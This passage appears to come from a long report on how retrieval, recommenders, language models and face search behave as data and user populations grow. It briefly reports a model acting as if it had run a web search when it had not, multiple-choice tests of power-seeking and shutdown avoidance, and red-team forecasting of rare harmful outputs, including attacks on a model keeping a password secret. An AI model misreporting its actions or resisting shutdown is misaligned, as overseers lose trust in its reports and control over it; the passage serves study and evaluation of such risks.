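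The account may also explain why gains flatten. As coverage rises, fewer questions are left for new documents to answer, so *G* shrinks, while every batch still adds distractors. On the open web, repetition partly offsets this harm, since a new page may state the same fact as the page it displaces. That may be why Ning's scores levelled off instead of falling. Where each fact has only one source, there is no repetition to offset the displacement.

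### Documents that are wrong

The formula treats *u* as constant, but new documents can lower it. If the model receives both the right document and a plausible wrong one, it may rely on the wrong one.

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, tested this with multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They turned each question into a short reference article containing the answer, then had a language model write 12 corrupted versions of each article. Some stated a wrong answer in the same confident tone, and others replaced the content with related filler. The table gives the percentage of 700 questions that each model got right. In the mixed corpus, about 79% of the retrieved passages were corrupted.

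| Model | No documents | Clean documents | Mixed corpus | Only wrong facts | Only filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 74.7 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 91.3 | 50.4 | 98.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 82.4 | 52.2 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 29.9 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 74.7 | 27.2 | 94.0 |

The five models performed almost identically with clean documents but very differently with wrong ones. How well a model did without documents poorly predicted how well it resisted wrong documents. Qwen3-32B did better than Opus 4.6 without documents but 45 points worse with wrong facts. Even with the mixed corpus, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B did worse than with no documents.

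The filler text used by Yang and colleagues can't support their conclusion that off-topic text is fairly harmless. Llama got 42% of answers right without documents and 94% with only filler, so the filler must still have revealed most of the answers. The damage from wrong facts is much clearer, although models newer than the five tested may be less affected.

The study kept the corpus the same size, so it measures the effect of wrong documents, not how quickly they accumulate. Growth doesn't necessarily raise their share. But many organisations publish a new version of a policy and leave the old ones in place. After five revisions, the corpus contains one correct version and five outdated ones, and all six closely match any question about the policy. Deleting or labelling old versions would help more than a better search method, because the outdated versions are also relevant to the question.

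### Which questions and users lose most

A system that returns a fixed number of passages does badly on questions that need many documents. On Wang's questions that asked for a complete set of facts, the file agent scored 56 and BM25 scored 27 at 42,587 documents, even though BM25 was ahead overall. A growing corpus can make this worse. If a manager asks for every customer who reported a certain fault, and the number of such customers rises from five to 50, five passages can no longer hold the answer, but the reply may look just as complete as before.

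Questions with no answer in the corpus are like searches for someone who isn't in a gallery. Wang and colleagues found that systems that searched once usually declined to answer these questions, while agents that kept searching sometimes gave an unsupported answer. The evidence is thin because there were only 20 such questions, but the risk probably grows with the corpus, since an agent that keeps searching can find more near misses.

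Lexical search works poorly for people who don't use the same words as the documents. When Wang and colleagues reworded a sample of about 150 questions, BM25 scored 63.9 on the smallest corpus, nine points below the file agent. It scored about 81 on a sample in the original wording. Weller and colleagues replaced the items in their 46-document test with synonyms, and BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while a leading embedding model's fell by 39%. BM25 might therefore return nothing useful to a new employee who asks about a project in everyday language, while a long-serving colleague who knows its code name notices no problem.

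These experiments grouped results by question rather than by user, so they can't establish which groups of users lose the most accuracy. Overall accuracy could easily mislead an operator about this. If most new documents cover a company's largest product, the system gains material for answering questions about that product. Customers with an older product gain nothing from the new pages, which can displace its only manual from the search results.

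## What more items and more users do to recommendations

A shop's web page may have room for 20 suggestions whether the shop sells 10,000 products or a million. Extra products can therefore push the one a customer wants off the page, much as extra documents can push out the one that answers a question. Extra customers affect suggestions differently, because a recommender learns from what people choose, so a million new customers can change what it suggests to someone whose own behaviour hasn't changed.

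### A larger catalogue and the item a user wants

Suppose 0.1% of a catalogue scores higher than the item a user wants. Among 10,000 items, about ten outrank it, so its expected rank is about 11 and it appears on a page of 20 recommendations. Among a million items, its expected rank is 1,001, and almost no users scroll that far. The model's accuracy at comparing two items hasn't changed, because it still scores the wanted item above a random other item 99.9% of the time.

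This calculation assumes that the new items resemble the old ones. If a bookshop starts selling garden tools, hardly any of them will outrank the novel a reader wants. Many of 100,000 new novels might, but the reader may also enjoy some of those. Most tests on stored data miss this benefit because they hide one item that the user chose and count every other item as wrong. They can therefore overstate the harm from growth, as can the MS MARCO test of document search.

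### Tests against a few random items

Ranking a whole catalogue for every test user takes a lot of computation, so many researchers rank the hidden item against only about 100 random others. In the example above, the chance that none of 100 random items outranks the hidden one is 0.999^100, or about 90%. This figure is the same for both catalogues, so the test gives an excellent result even in the larger one, where the user would never see the item.

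Krichene and Rendle showed in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020) that tests that rank an item against a random sample of other items can also pick the wrong recommender. If an item's true rank is *r* among *n* items, each randomly sampled item outranks it with probability (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1), so the number of sampled items that outrank it follows a binomial distribution.

In one example with 10,000 items and five test cases, recommender A ranks the right item 100th every time. Recommender C ranks it second once and badly the other four times. On a page of ten suggestions, C succeeds once and A never does. But if the test ranks the right item against only 99 random items, A puts it in the top ten practically every time and looks perfect. Average precision here gives full credit for first place, half for second, a third for third and so on. By that measure, C scored ten times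 as high as A when all the items were ranked, but came last in the test with sampled items.

The same thing happened with real recommenders and the film choices of 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film-rating website. The recommender that most often put the hidden film in its top ten came last when Krichene and Rendle ranked that film against only 100 random films, and the worst recommender came first. The best recommender was excellent for some users but ranked the hidden film near the bottom for more than 1,600 others. A small sample penalises those low rankings heavily, although a user who looks only at the top ten doesn't care whether a film is 500th or 3,000th.

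As the sample shrinks, the usual ranking measures all come to put recommenders in the same order as the AUC, which is the chance that a right item outranks a random wrong one. The AUC is a one-to-one measure and, like the equal error rate in face recognition, stays about the same as the population grows, so an operator can't use it to see how a growing catalogue affects recommendations.

### Corrections and the dispute over them

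The simplest correction that Krichene and Rendle propose scales the sampled rank up to the full catalogue, where *m* is the number of random items:

estimated rank = 1 + (sampled rank − 1) × (*n* − 1)/*m*

When an item is ranked against 100 random items from a catalogue of a million, second place gives an estimated rank of about 10,001 and first place gives an estimated rank of 1. An item whose true rank is 1,001 therefore gets an estimate of 1 about 90% of the time and 10,001 or more the rest of the time. The average estimate equals the true rank, but a test that used these estimates would put 90% of such items in the top 20, when none belong there.

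Their other corrections adjust the credit for each sampled rank, which brings the average score closer to the true one but increases random variation. On the film data, one correction put two recommenders in the right order with fewer than 60 random films, while the uncorrected test needed more than 1,000, about a third of the catalogue. Even so, Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling wherever a full ranking is possible.

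In *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) call the issue a major controversy and defend sampling because real catalogues can contain tens of millions of items. They accept that sampling has a "blind spot" at the top of the list. If an item ranks first among 100 sampled from 10,000, we know only that its true rank is probably somewhere in the top 100 or so. They therefore keep doubling the sample for any user whose item comes first, until another item outranks it or the sample reaches a limit. This gave more accurate results for the top of the list while keeping the average sample small.

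Others doubt that sampling is necessary. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, calculated that an item ranked 14,878th out of 100,000 has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 against 100 random items. On online shopping data, one model was 49.5% better than another at putting the right item first when all items were ranked, but 1.6% worse in the sampled test. Ranking all 172,756 items in that catalogue 887,369 times took 205 seconds on one graphics processor.

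At that speed, ranking 20 million items for 100,000 test users would take about 45 minutes, so many companies could run a full ranking. When a full ranking is too slow, Hidasi and Czapp recommend testing fewer users instead of fewer items. This seems the better default, because a random sample of users gives a noisier result but doesn't make the catalogue look smaller than it is. Li's method is more useful for models that take a long time to score each item.

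Sampling can also weaken the recommender itself, since many models learn by comparing chosen items with a sample of others. In *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling*, Subbiah, Rendle and Aggarwal (2024) used the simple rank correction during training, with catalogues of about 20,000 films and 41,000 songs. The correction generally improved one of the two training methods they studied, and helped most when the samples were small.

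### New items and rarely chosen ones

A growing catalogue always contains items that nobody has chosen yet. A recommender that learns only from users' choices has no vector for these items, so engineers often train a second network to produce one from an item's text and pictures, using the vectors of older items as training targets.

In *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, Meehan and Pauwels (2025) found that these networks also learn to favour certain items. They ranked 12,601 new electronics products for each user. With one method, 50 products filled 27.6% of the places in users' top 20s, about 70 times an equal share, and 1,326 never appeared for anyone. The favoured products often resembled best-sellers, but many interested only a handful of people.

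This was partly because these systems score items by the dot product, which favours long vectors. Meehan and Pauwels made the vectors' lengths more equal after training. For the same method, their measure of how evenly products appeared rose from 0.15 to 0.33, while the share of users' chosen products that made the top 20 fell from 3.8% to 3.6%. The new products competed only with one another, so the test doesn't show how many would have appeared alongside established ones.

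Items that have been on sale for years can also be hard to find if few people choose them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail*, studied a newer kind of recommender, in which a model writes out an item's code one piece at a time. Similar items have codes that begin the same way. At each step the model keeps only the 50 most probable beginnings, and a beginning's probability is the total for all the items that share it. The model can therefore discard a suitable item early because the items that share its beginning are unpopular.

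Huang and colleagues found that in test cases where the user's next choice came from the least popular 80% of the catalogue, only 5% to 12% of these items reached the final 50. Keeping 75 beginnings instead of 50 brought in 66 more of them on one set of Amazon products, but the number that reached the top ten fell by one. The model was ranking unpopular items too low even when it found them.

Huang and colleagues' fix adds 25 rarely chosen items that other people chose along with things in the user's history, and raises the scores of those with the most such support. In the main comparison, the share of rarely chosen targets in the top ten rose by 2.5 to 13.3 percentage points, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved. This supports the view that engineering can offset the problems growth causes, although they didn't test whether the fix keeps working as a catalogue grows.

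### How other people's choices shape a recommendation

Many recommenders start from a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating or click in the few cells where the system has a record. **Matrix factorisation** fills in the empty cells. It gives each user and item a short vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Training adjusts the vectors until the predictions match the known cells as closely as possible.

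A table of a million users and 100,000 items has 100 billion cells, but a model with a 50-number vector for each user and item stores only 55 million numbers. It can't record every person's tastes separately, so it keeps the patterns that explain the most data and uses them to predict the rest.

More users usually make a recommender's guesses more accurate. Suppose 1% of people like a certain film. With 1,000 users, about ten like it, and an estimate of its popularity is typically off by about a third. With 100,000 users, the typical error is about 3%. Estimates of finer patterns, such as which other films those people like, improve in the same way, so someone with common tastes benefits a lot from more users.

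Other users' ratings can also lead to wrong predictions about people with unusual tastes. Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* that these systems use shared likes to predict shared dislikes. If Alice and Bob both enjoy one item and Alice dislikes another, the system predicts that Bob probably dislikes it too. Two items that appeal to different people therefore get distant vectors, and no single user vector can be close to both.

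Guo and colleagues proved that when a system represents each user with a single vector, some sets of items can never appear together in anyone's top suggestions, even if each item can appear separately. Someone from a cultural minority might get either the minority's films or the popular films they also like, but not both. Adding items to the catalogue doesn't remove the problem, but giving each user several vectors, one for each interest, can.

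### When the majority grows and the minority does not

A hypothetical platform has 900 majority users and 100 minority users. Each group has its own 100 items, and everyone likes all of their own group's items and none of the other's. The majority supplies 90,000 likes and the minority 10,000, or 10% of the total. If the majority grows to 9,000 users, it supplies 900,000 likes, and the minority's share falls to about 1%. The minority's likes haven't changed, but a model that leaves them out now loses only about 1% of the data.

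Mathematicians measure the strength of a pattern in such a table by its singular value. For a block in which everyone likes everything, this is the square root of the number of likes. Suppose the majority's tastes also contain a weaker second pattern, such as a split between fans of older and newer films. If the majority grows tenfold and the newcomers have the same mix of tastes, the strength of both patterns is multiplied by √10, or about 3.2.

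| Pattern | Strength with 900 majority users | Strength with 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's main taste | 300 | 949 |
| Majority's second taste | 60 | 190 |
| Minority's taste | 100 | 100 |

A model with room for two patterns would at first keep the majority's main taste and the minority's taste. After the growth, it would keep two majority tastes and drop the minority's. Majority users would get finer distinctions between films, but minority users would lose the only pattern that described them.

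Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, proved a result of this kind. It has four main assumptions:

- The groups' tastes don't overlap at all, so each group rates the other's items at zero.
- The weakest pattern in the majority's ratings is stronger than the strongest pattern in the minority's.
- The system keeps only patterns above a certain strength, and this cut-off lies between those two values.
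- Users rate honestly, and the system gives each of them its top item, choosing the more popular one if there is a tie.

Under these conditions, every majority user gets their favourite item, and every minority user gets a popular item that they value at zero.

The theorem describes a platform at one size, and its cut-off is a fixed number. With a cut-off of 50, the system keeps the minority's pattern in the table however large the majority becomes. At 150, it drops the pattern even when the majority has only 900 users. Growth harms the minority only if the cut-off rises as the platform grows, which happens when a model has a fixed number of dimensions. An operator could therefore protect the minority by adding dimensions as the platform grows, although this takes more memory and computation.

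Majority users can also help by deliberately engaging with a neglected item. Fedorova and colleagues proved that if enough of them do, the item's pattern can become strong enough to survive, without worsening anyone's recommendations. They also simulated this with a language model trained to recommend books from Goodreads. When 80% of the readers who preferred popular books also added niche ones to their shelves, recommendations for the targeted niche readers could improve significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The effect of adding users therefore depends on what they choose as well as how many there are.

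### Comparisons by gender, age and country

Several studies have examined whether recommenders serve smaller groups worse. *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared accuracy across demographic groups on two datasets and found differences by gender on both and by age on one. Accuracy was sometimes lower for smaller groups, but not always.

A later reproduction, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), found that recommendations were less useful for women than for men and worsened steadily with users' age. They were better for people from countries with more users in the data. But accuracy was also strongly predicted by how much people used the service and how popular their choices were, and both varied between groups. People from a country with few users might get poor recommendations because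 there are few of them, because they have used the service less, or because they like less popular music.

These studies compare different groups at one point in time, so they don't measure what happens to a group when others join. The same is true of *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan. Search terms that could be either Russian or Kyrgyz led to significantly more Russian recommendations than Kyrgyz ones, with an odds ratio of 4.8. Russian has more speakers and probably far more videos, so the audit can't separate the effect of a large audience from that of a large catalogue.

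As in document search, rising overall accuracy can hide harm to some users. Suppose a recommender satisfies 50% of 900 majority users and 40% of 100 minority users, or 49% overall. The majority then grows to 9,000, and the system satisfies 55% of them but only 20% of the minority. Overall accuracy rises to almost 55%, while accuracy for the minority has halved. *The demographics of cool popularity and recommender performance for different groups* reports a milder case in real data, where several methods raised their average by serving the dominant groups better without serving the others any better.

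### What adults' choices do to children's recommendations

A direct test of growth would add majority users in steps while keeping a minority's records and the catalogue fixed. Few studies come close. In the closest, *Can we leverage rating patterns from traditional users to enhance recommendations* (2018), Madrazo Azpiazu, Green and colleagues added adults' film ratings to children's.

The children's ratings came from Dogo Movies, a website where children review films. The researchers added about a million ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users, so the children's ratings made up less than 2% of the training data. They measured how well three methods predicted other ratings by the children. The table gives the root-mean-square error in rating points, an average that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

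| Ratings used | Method based on similar users | Method based on similar items | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children only | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Children and all the adults | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Children and adults who had rated children's films | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Adding the adults increased the error of all three methods, and choosing adults with more relevant experience reduced the added error only a little. Matrix factorisation's error rose least, by about 7%, compared with 52% for the method based on similar users.

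Different tastes may not be the main reason, though. The children gave nearly everything four or five stars, while the adults used the whole scale, so a model that learned from the adults would predict ratings that were too low for the children. That would raise the error even if the model still ranked the children's favourite films first. Including the adults also added thousands of films, so the catalogue grew along with the number of users.

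The same study has some evidence that more users help when they are similar. When the researchers kept only the 156 children who had rated at least 20 films, instead of all 5,496, errors rose slightly with every method. They attribute this to having fewer children to learn from. Hidasi and Czapp likewise found that two recommenders for online shops became less accurate when trained on shorter periods of data. The more complex one was 5.7% better than the simpler one with all the data, but 29.6% worse with only the last 14 days. This shows the value of more records, which can come from new users or more activity by existing ones.

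Studies of music recommenders disagree about whether leaving out adults' data helps children. Schedl and Bauer (2017), in *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents*, tailored a recommender to different age groups on the music service Last.fm. Accuracy improved for every group up to age 18 and fell for adults. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, used a later, larger Last.fm dataset, in which listeners aged 12 to 16 accounted for only 7% of plays. They found that children didn't necessarily get worse recommendations than mainstream listeners, and that training on children alone didn't always help.

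The theorem assumes separate tastes, but these listeners' tastes overlap. Ungruh and colleagues compared the average mix of genres played by children with that played by mainstream listeners and found a difference of 0.004, on a measure where zero means the mixes are identical. Children's tastes differed significantly in several genres, including rap, punk and jazz, but the two groups had most of their listening in common. An influx of adults is therefore a greater risk to a child whose favourite music adults ignore than to one who mostly listens to the same music as adults.

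## What changes when many more people use the same model

A language model that its developer doesn't change has the same chance of answering a given question badly however many people use it, unlike a recommender that learns from its users. More questions still produce more bad answers in total. New users may also ask different kinds of questions, which can change the share of answers that are bad.

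### Failures too rare for a test to catch

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, but over a billion queries the model gives about 1,000. A test of 10,000 queries that finds no dangerous answers is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to about three in 10,000, or 300,000 dangerous answers per billion queries.

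ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that at the current scale of use, events that developers never observed are likely to become prominent. Running the model and counting failures is impractical for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

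### Forecasting from near misses

A language model chooses its words partly at random. If someone asks the same forbidden question 10,000 times, a model that refused at first may comply once or twice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the **elicitation probability**, *p*, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can sample many answers and count, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful text directly from the model.
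2. Keep the ten highest probabilities, because much of the risk comes from the most dangerous queries.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Extreme-value theory, which also describes the best wrong score in a growing gallery, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ, then log *S* ≈ *a*ψ + *b*, which is a straight line.
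4. Fit the line and extend it to the number of queries expected in use, *n*. The score that one query in *n* should exceed is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back into a probability.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the most dangerous has one of 1%. On a line through those two points, each tenfold increase in queries halves −log *p*, which is the same as taking the square root of *p*. The forecast for the most dangerous query is therefore 10% among 10,000 queries, 32% among 100,000 and 56% among a million. A developer who had seen nothing worse than 1% in the test would expect users sending a million queries to find one that works more than half the time.

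The forecast also gives the chance of at least one bad answer across all the queries, which is one minus the product of their (1 − *p*) values. This is the same multiplication as for a face gallery. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

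The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

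The forecasting method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues tried 100,000 variations of the model's standing instructions, and the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of five percentage points.

The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion takes six. They expect the line to hold further out, but any error in its slope makes the forecast less accurate with each extra power of ten.

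### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Measuring a small elicitation probability by sampling answers takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why a single answer isn't enough. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

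| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues measure such chances with fewer samples by making an unsafe version of the model, shifting its internal activity away from refusal. They sample answers from this version and give each harmful one a weight, which is the real model's probability of writing that answer divided by the unsafe version's. An answer that the unsafe version writes 1,000 times as often as the real model counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. Harmless answers get a weight of zero, and the average weight estimates the real model's chance of giving a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500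 samples were enough to estimate a chance of one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model.

The researchers also had another model reword 309 of the requests, each in 25 ordinary ways. For Llama-3.1-8B, one question about spreading xenophobia had about a one in 8 million chance of a harmful answer in its original wording, and a 28% chance in another. More users therefore add risk even if they all want to know the same things, because they phrase their questions differently.

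Angell and colleagues could use 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question had versions in both parts. New users with new questions would be a harder test.

### When future queries differ from the tested ones

Forecasts from either kind of measurement assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it is false.

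Even without new users, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied Jones's method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They split the prompts at random into a small test set and a larger set representing real use. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

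The forecast can be wrong if one kind of attack is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, because the fitted line then describes only the other queries. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks raised the forecast's average squared error from 3.1 to 13.8.

A better way of drawing the line can't supply information that the test lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model to fail more predictably. This cut the squared error by a factor of about three on held-out WildChat prompts. But the training requires examples of the queries expected in use, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of queries that nobody anticipated.

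OpenAI has some evidence on how much the mix of queries changes in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They used the rate of bad replacements to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

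For GPT-5.4, the researchers could separate the causes of error. Using conversations from the previous model's users instead of GPT-5.4's own users changed the estimates by at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. In the worst case, the researchers forecast that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2.

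A gap of a few months therefore made these forecasts only slightly worse, but a longer gap can make them much worse. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions for recent models were within about a factor of three on average. But for six kinds of failure linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Few people used chatbots that way when those conversations took place.

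Replaying conversations also can't replace forecasts of very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit could happen almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

### Developers' figures on rare harms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of the company's weekly users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to its CEO, as cited by Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The last column of the table assumes that the rates of distress stayed the same as the user base grew.

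| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Not all of these people are victims of a model failure, and many would have been in distress anyway. The number of failures also depends on how often the model responds badly to them. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. If the rate of bad responses falls by 65% while the number of users grows by an eighth, the total still falls by about 61%. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the rate in ordinary use before or after the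 update, so readers can't work out how many bad responses remained.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality. The researchers measured the potential for harm because they usually couldn't see what users later believed or did.

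Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. If a model's users were mostly programmers and many people then joined to ask for personal advice, its overall rate would rise even though the model hadn't changed. Such shifts in who uses a model make trends hard to interpret. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had changed, different people were giving feedback, or users had come to trust AI more.

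### How an average can hide the newest users

A model's overall error rate is a weighted sum of the rates for each group:

overall error = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *w*₃*e*₃ + …

Here *w* is a group's share of all queries and *e* is the error rate on those queries. In the following invented example, a chatbot gains many users, including speakers of a language it hasn't served before. The error rate for each kind of query stays the same.

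| Kind of query | Error rate | Queries before growth | Queries after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions in English | 5% | 600 | 8,600 |
| Specialist questions in English | 15% | 400 | 400 |
| Questions in the new language | 30% | 0 | 1,000 |
| All queries | – | 9.0% wrong | 7.9% wrong |

The average improves although the model is no better at anything, because most of the new queries are easy. Speakers of the new language ask 10% of the questions and receive 38% of the wrong answers. In the earlier recommender example, growth made the minority's suggestions worse, but here the quality of service is the same for everyone as before.

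The average can also make an improved model look worse. Suppose the developer cuts every error rate by a fifth, while the new language grows to 40% of queries and everyday English falls to 56%. The overall error rate rises to 12.3%, even though the model has improved for everyone.

Developers publish little that would reveal such differences. OpenAI reports what people of different ages used ChatGPT for in September 2026, but this data covers topics, not errors. Its 2025 estimates of distress are averages over all users, so the rate among teenagers or speakers of a recently added language could be several times higher without changing them much.

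As with a face match, a change in the mix of users also affects how far a reviewer can trust a safety flag. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 1% of 100,000 established users are in crisis, the classifier flags 900 people correctly and 990 wrongly, so 48% of flags are right. If only 0.1% of 100,000 new users are in crisis, it flags 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only 8% are right. Reviewers used to the established users would trust the new flags far too much.

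The same arithmetic makes it harder to estimate how common a rare condition is. If the true rate were 0.07%, this classifier would flag about 1.06% of users, about 15 times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in how it measures rare conversations can significantly change the numbers it reports.

### Training on data from new places

Developers can also add newcomers' data to the training set, which can change the model's answers for everyone. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on this, because they often pool patient records from different places.

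Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using records from 12 US hospitals. They measured accuracy by the AUC, here the chance that a patient who died had received a higher risk score than one who survived. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. More data makes a model's estimates steadier, but data from a different kind of hospital can add patterns that don't apply locally.

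To choose which hospitals' records to add, Shen and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could tell two hospitals' records apart. At hospital 199, adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding the three most similar also reduced accuracy for the worst-served group of patients from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, adding similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group there from 58% to 83%.

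The result at hospital 199 may be partly chance. About 96% of its patients were white, so a test of 400 patients would include only about 15 from all other groups combined. Shen and colleagues also suspect that the small samples affected the result.

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) looked more closely at patient groups in the same 12 hospitals. Its experiments started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. At hospital 458, every addition improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly all reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, middle and worst choice of hospital to add.

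| Group | Best choice | Middle choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Patients recorded as "Other" | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| White patients | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |

Tan and colleagues found that adding more people from a badly served group to the training data didn't reliably help that group. Neither a larger share of the group in the data nor a larger number of its patients predicted an improvement.

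A better predictor was whether the new data brought the model's predicted rate of the outcome closer to the group's true rate. This link is partly arithmetic, since a model whose predicted rate is off by ten percentage points must be wrong about at least 10% of patients. Hospitals also can't use this predictor before training the model on the new data, because they can only see the new predicted rate afterward.

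Tan and colleagues saw similar conflicts between groups at a Boston hospital. When they added emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions, accuracy fell by 4.2 points for Black patients and rose by 1.6 for white patients, while overall accuracy barely changed. But the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, far too few to establish whether the new data had made the model less accurate for them.

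## How to test again when the population changes

A police force that has tested its face search with 1 million booking photographs, taken when people are arrested, knows how well the search works with that gallery. If the force then adds 11 million driving-licence photographs, it could run a full new test, raise the threshold to suit the larger gallery, or just start searching and watch for mistakes.

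### A full test, a new threshold or monitoring

Resetting the threshold takes little work. If the software makes a separate comparison with every entry, the operator can calculate the required FMR from the gallery size without running any searches. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021), the main international standard for these tests, describes how to plot misses against gallery size while adjusting the threshold to keep the FPIR constant.

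The calculation assumes that the old error measurements apply to the new people and photographs, and it fails for algorithms that don't make separate comparisons. ISO/IEC expects misses to increase with some of these algorithms as the gallery grows, even though the FPIR stays fixed, so an operator who watched only the false alarms wouldn't notice the increase.

Pangelinan and colleagues found that the best threshold also depends on the quality of each probe, so the force can't rely on a new threshold alone. But keeping the old one doesn't help with blurred images either, and it lets false alarms rise.

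Monitoring covers real photographs, officers and searches, but many errors are never discovered. If a search misses someone who is enrolled, police usually can't tell whether the system made an error or the person isn't enrolled. A false match may be discovered only after police have questioned or arrested an innocent person.

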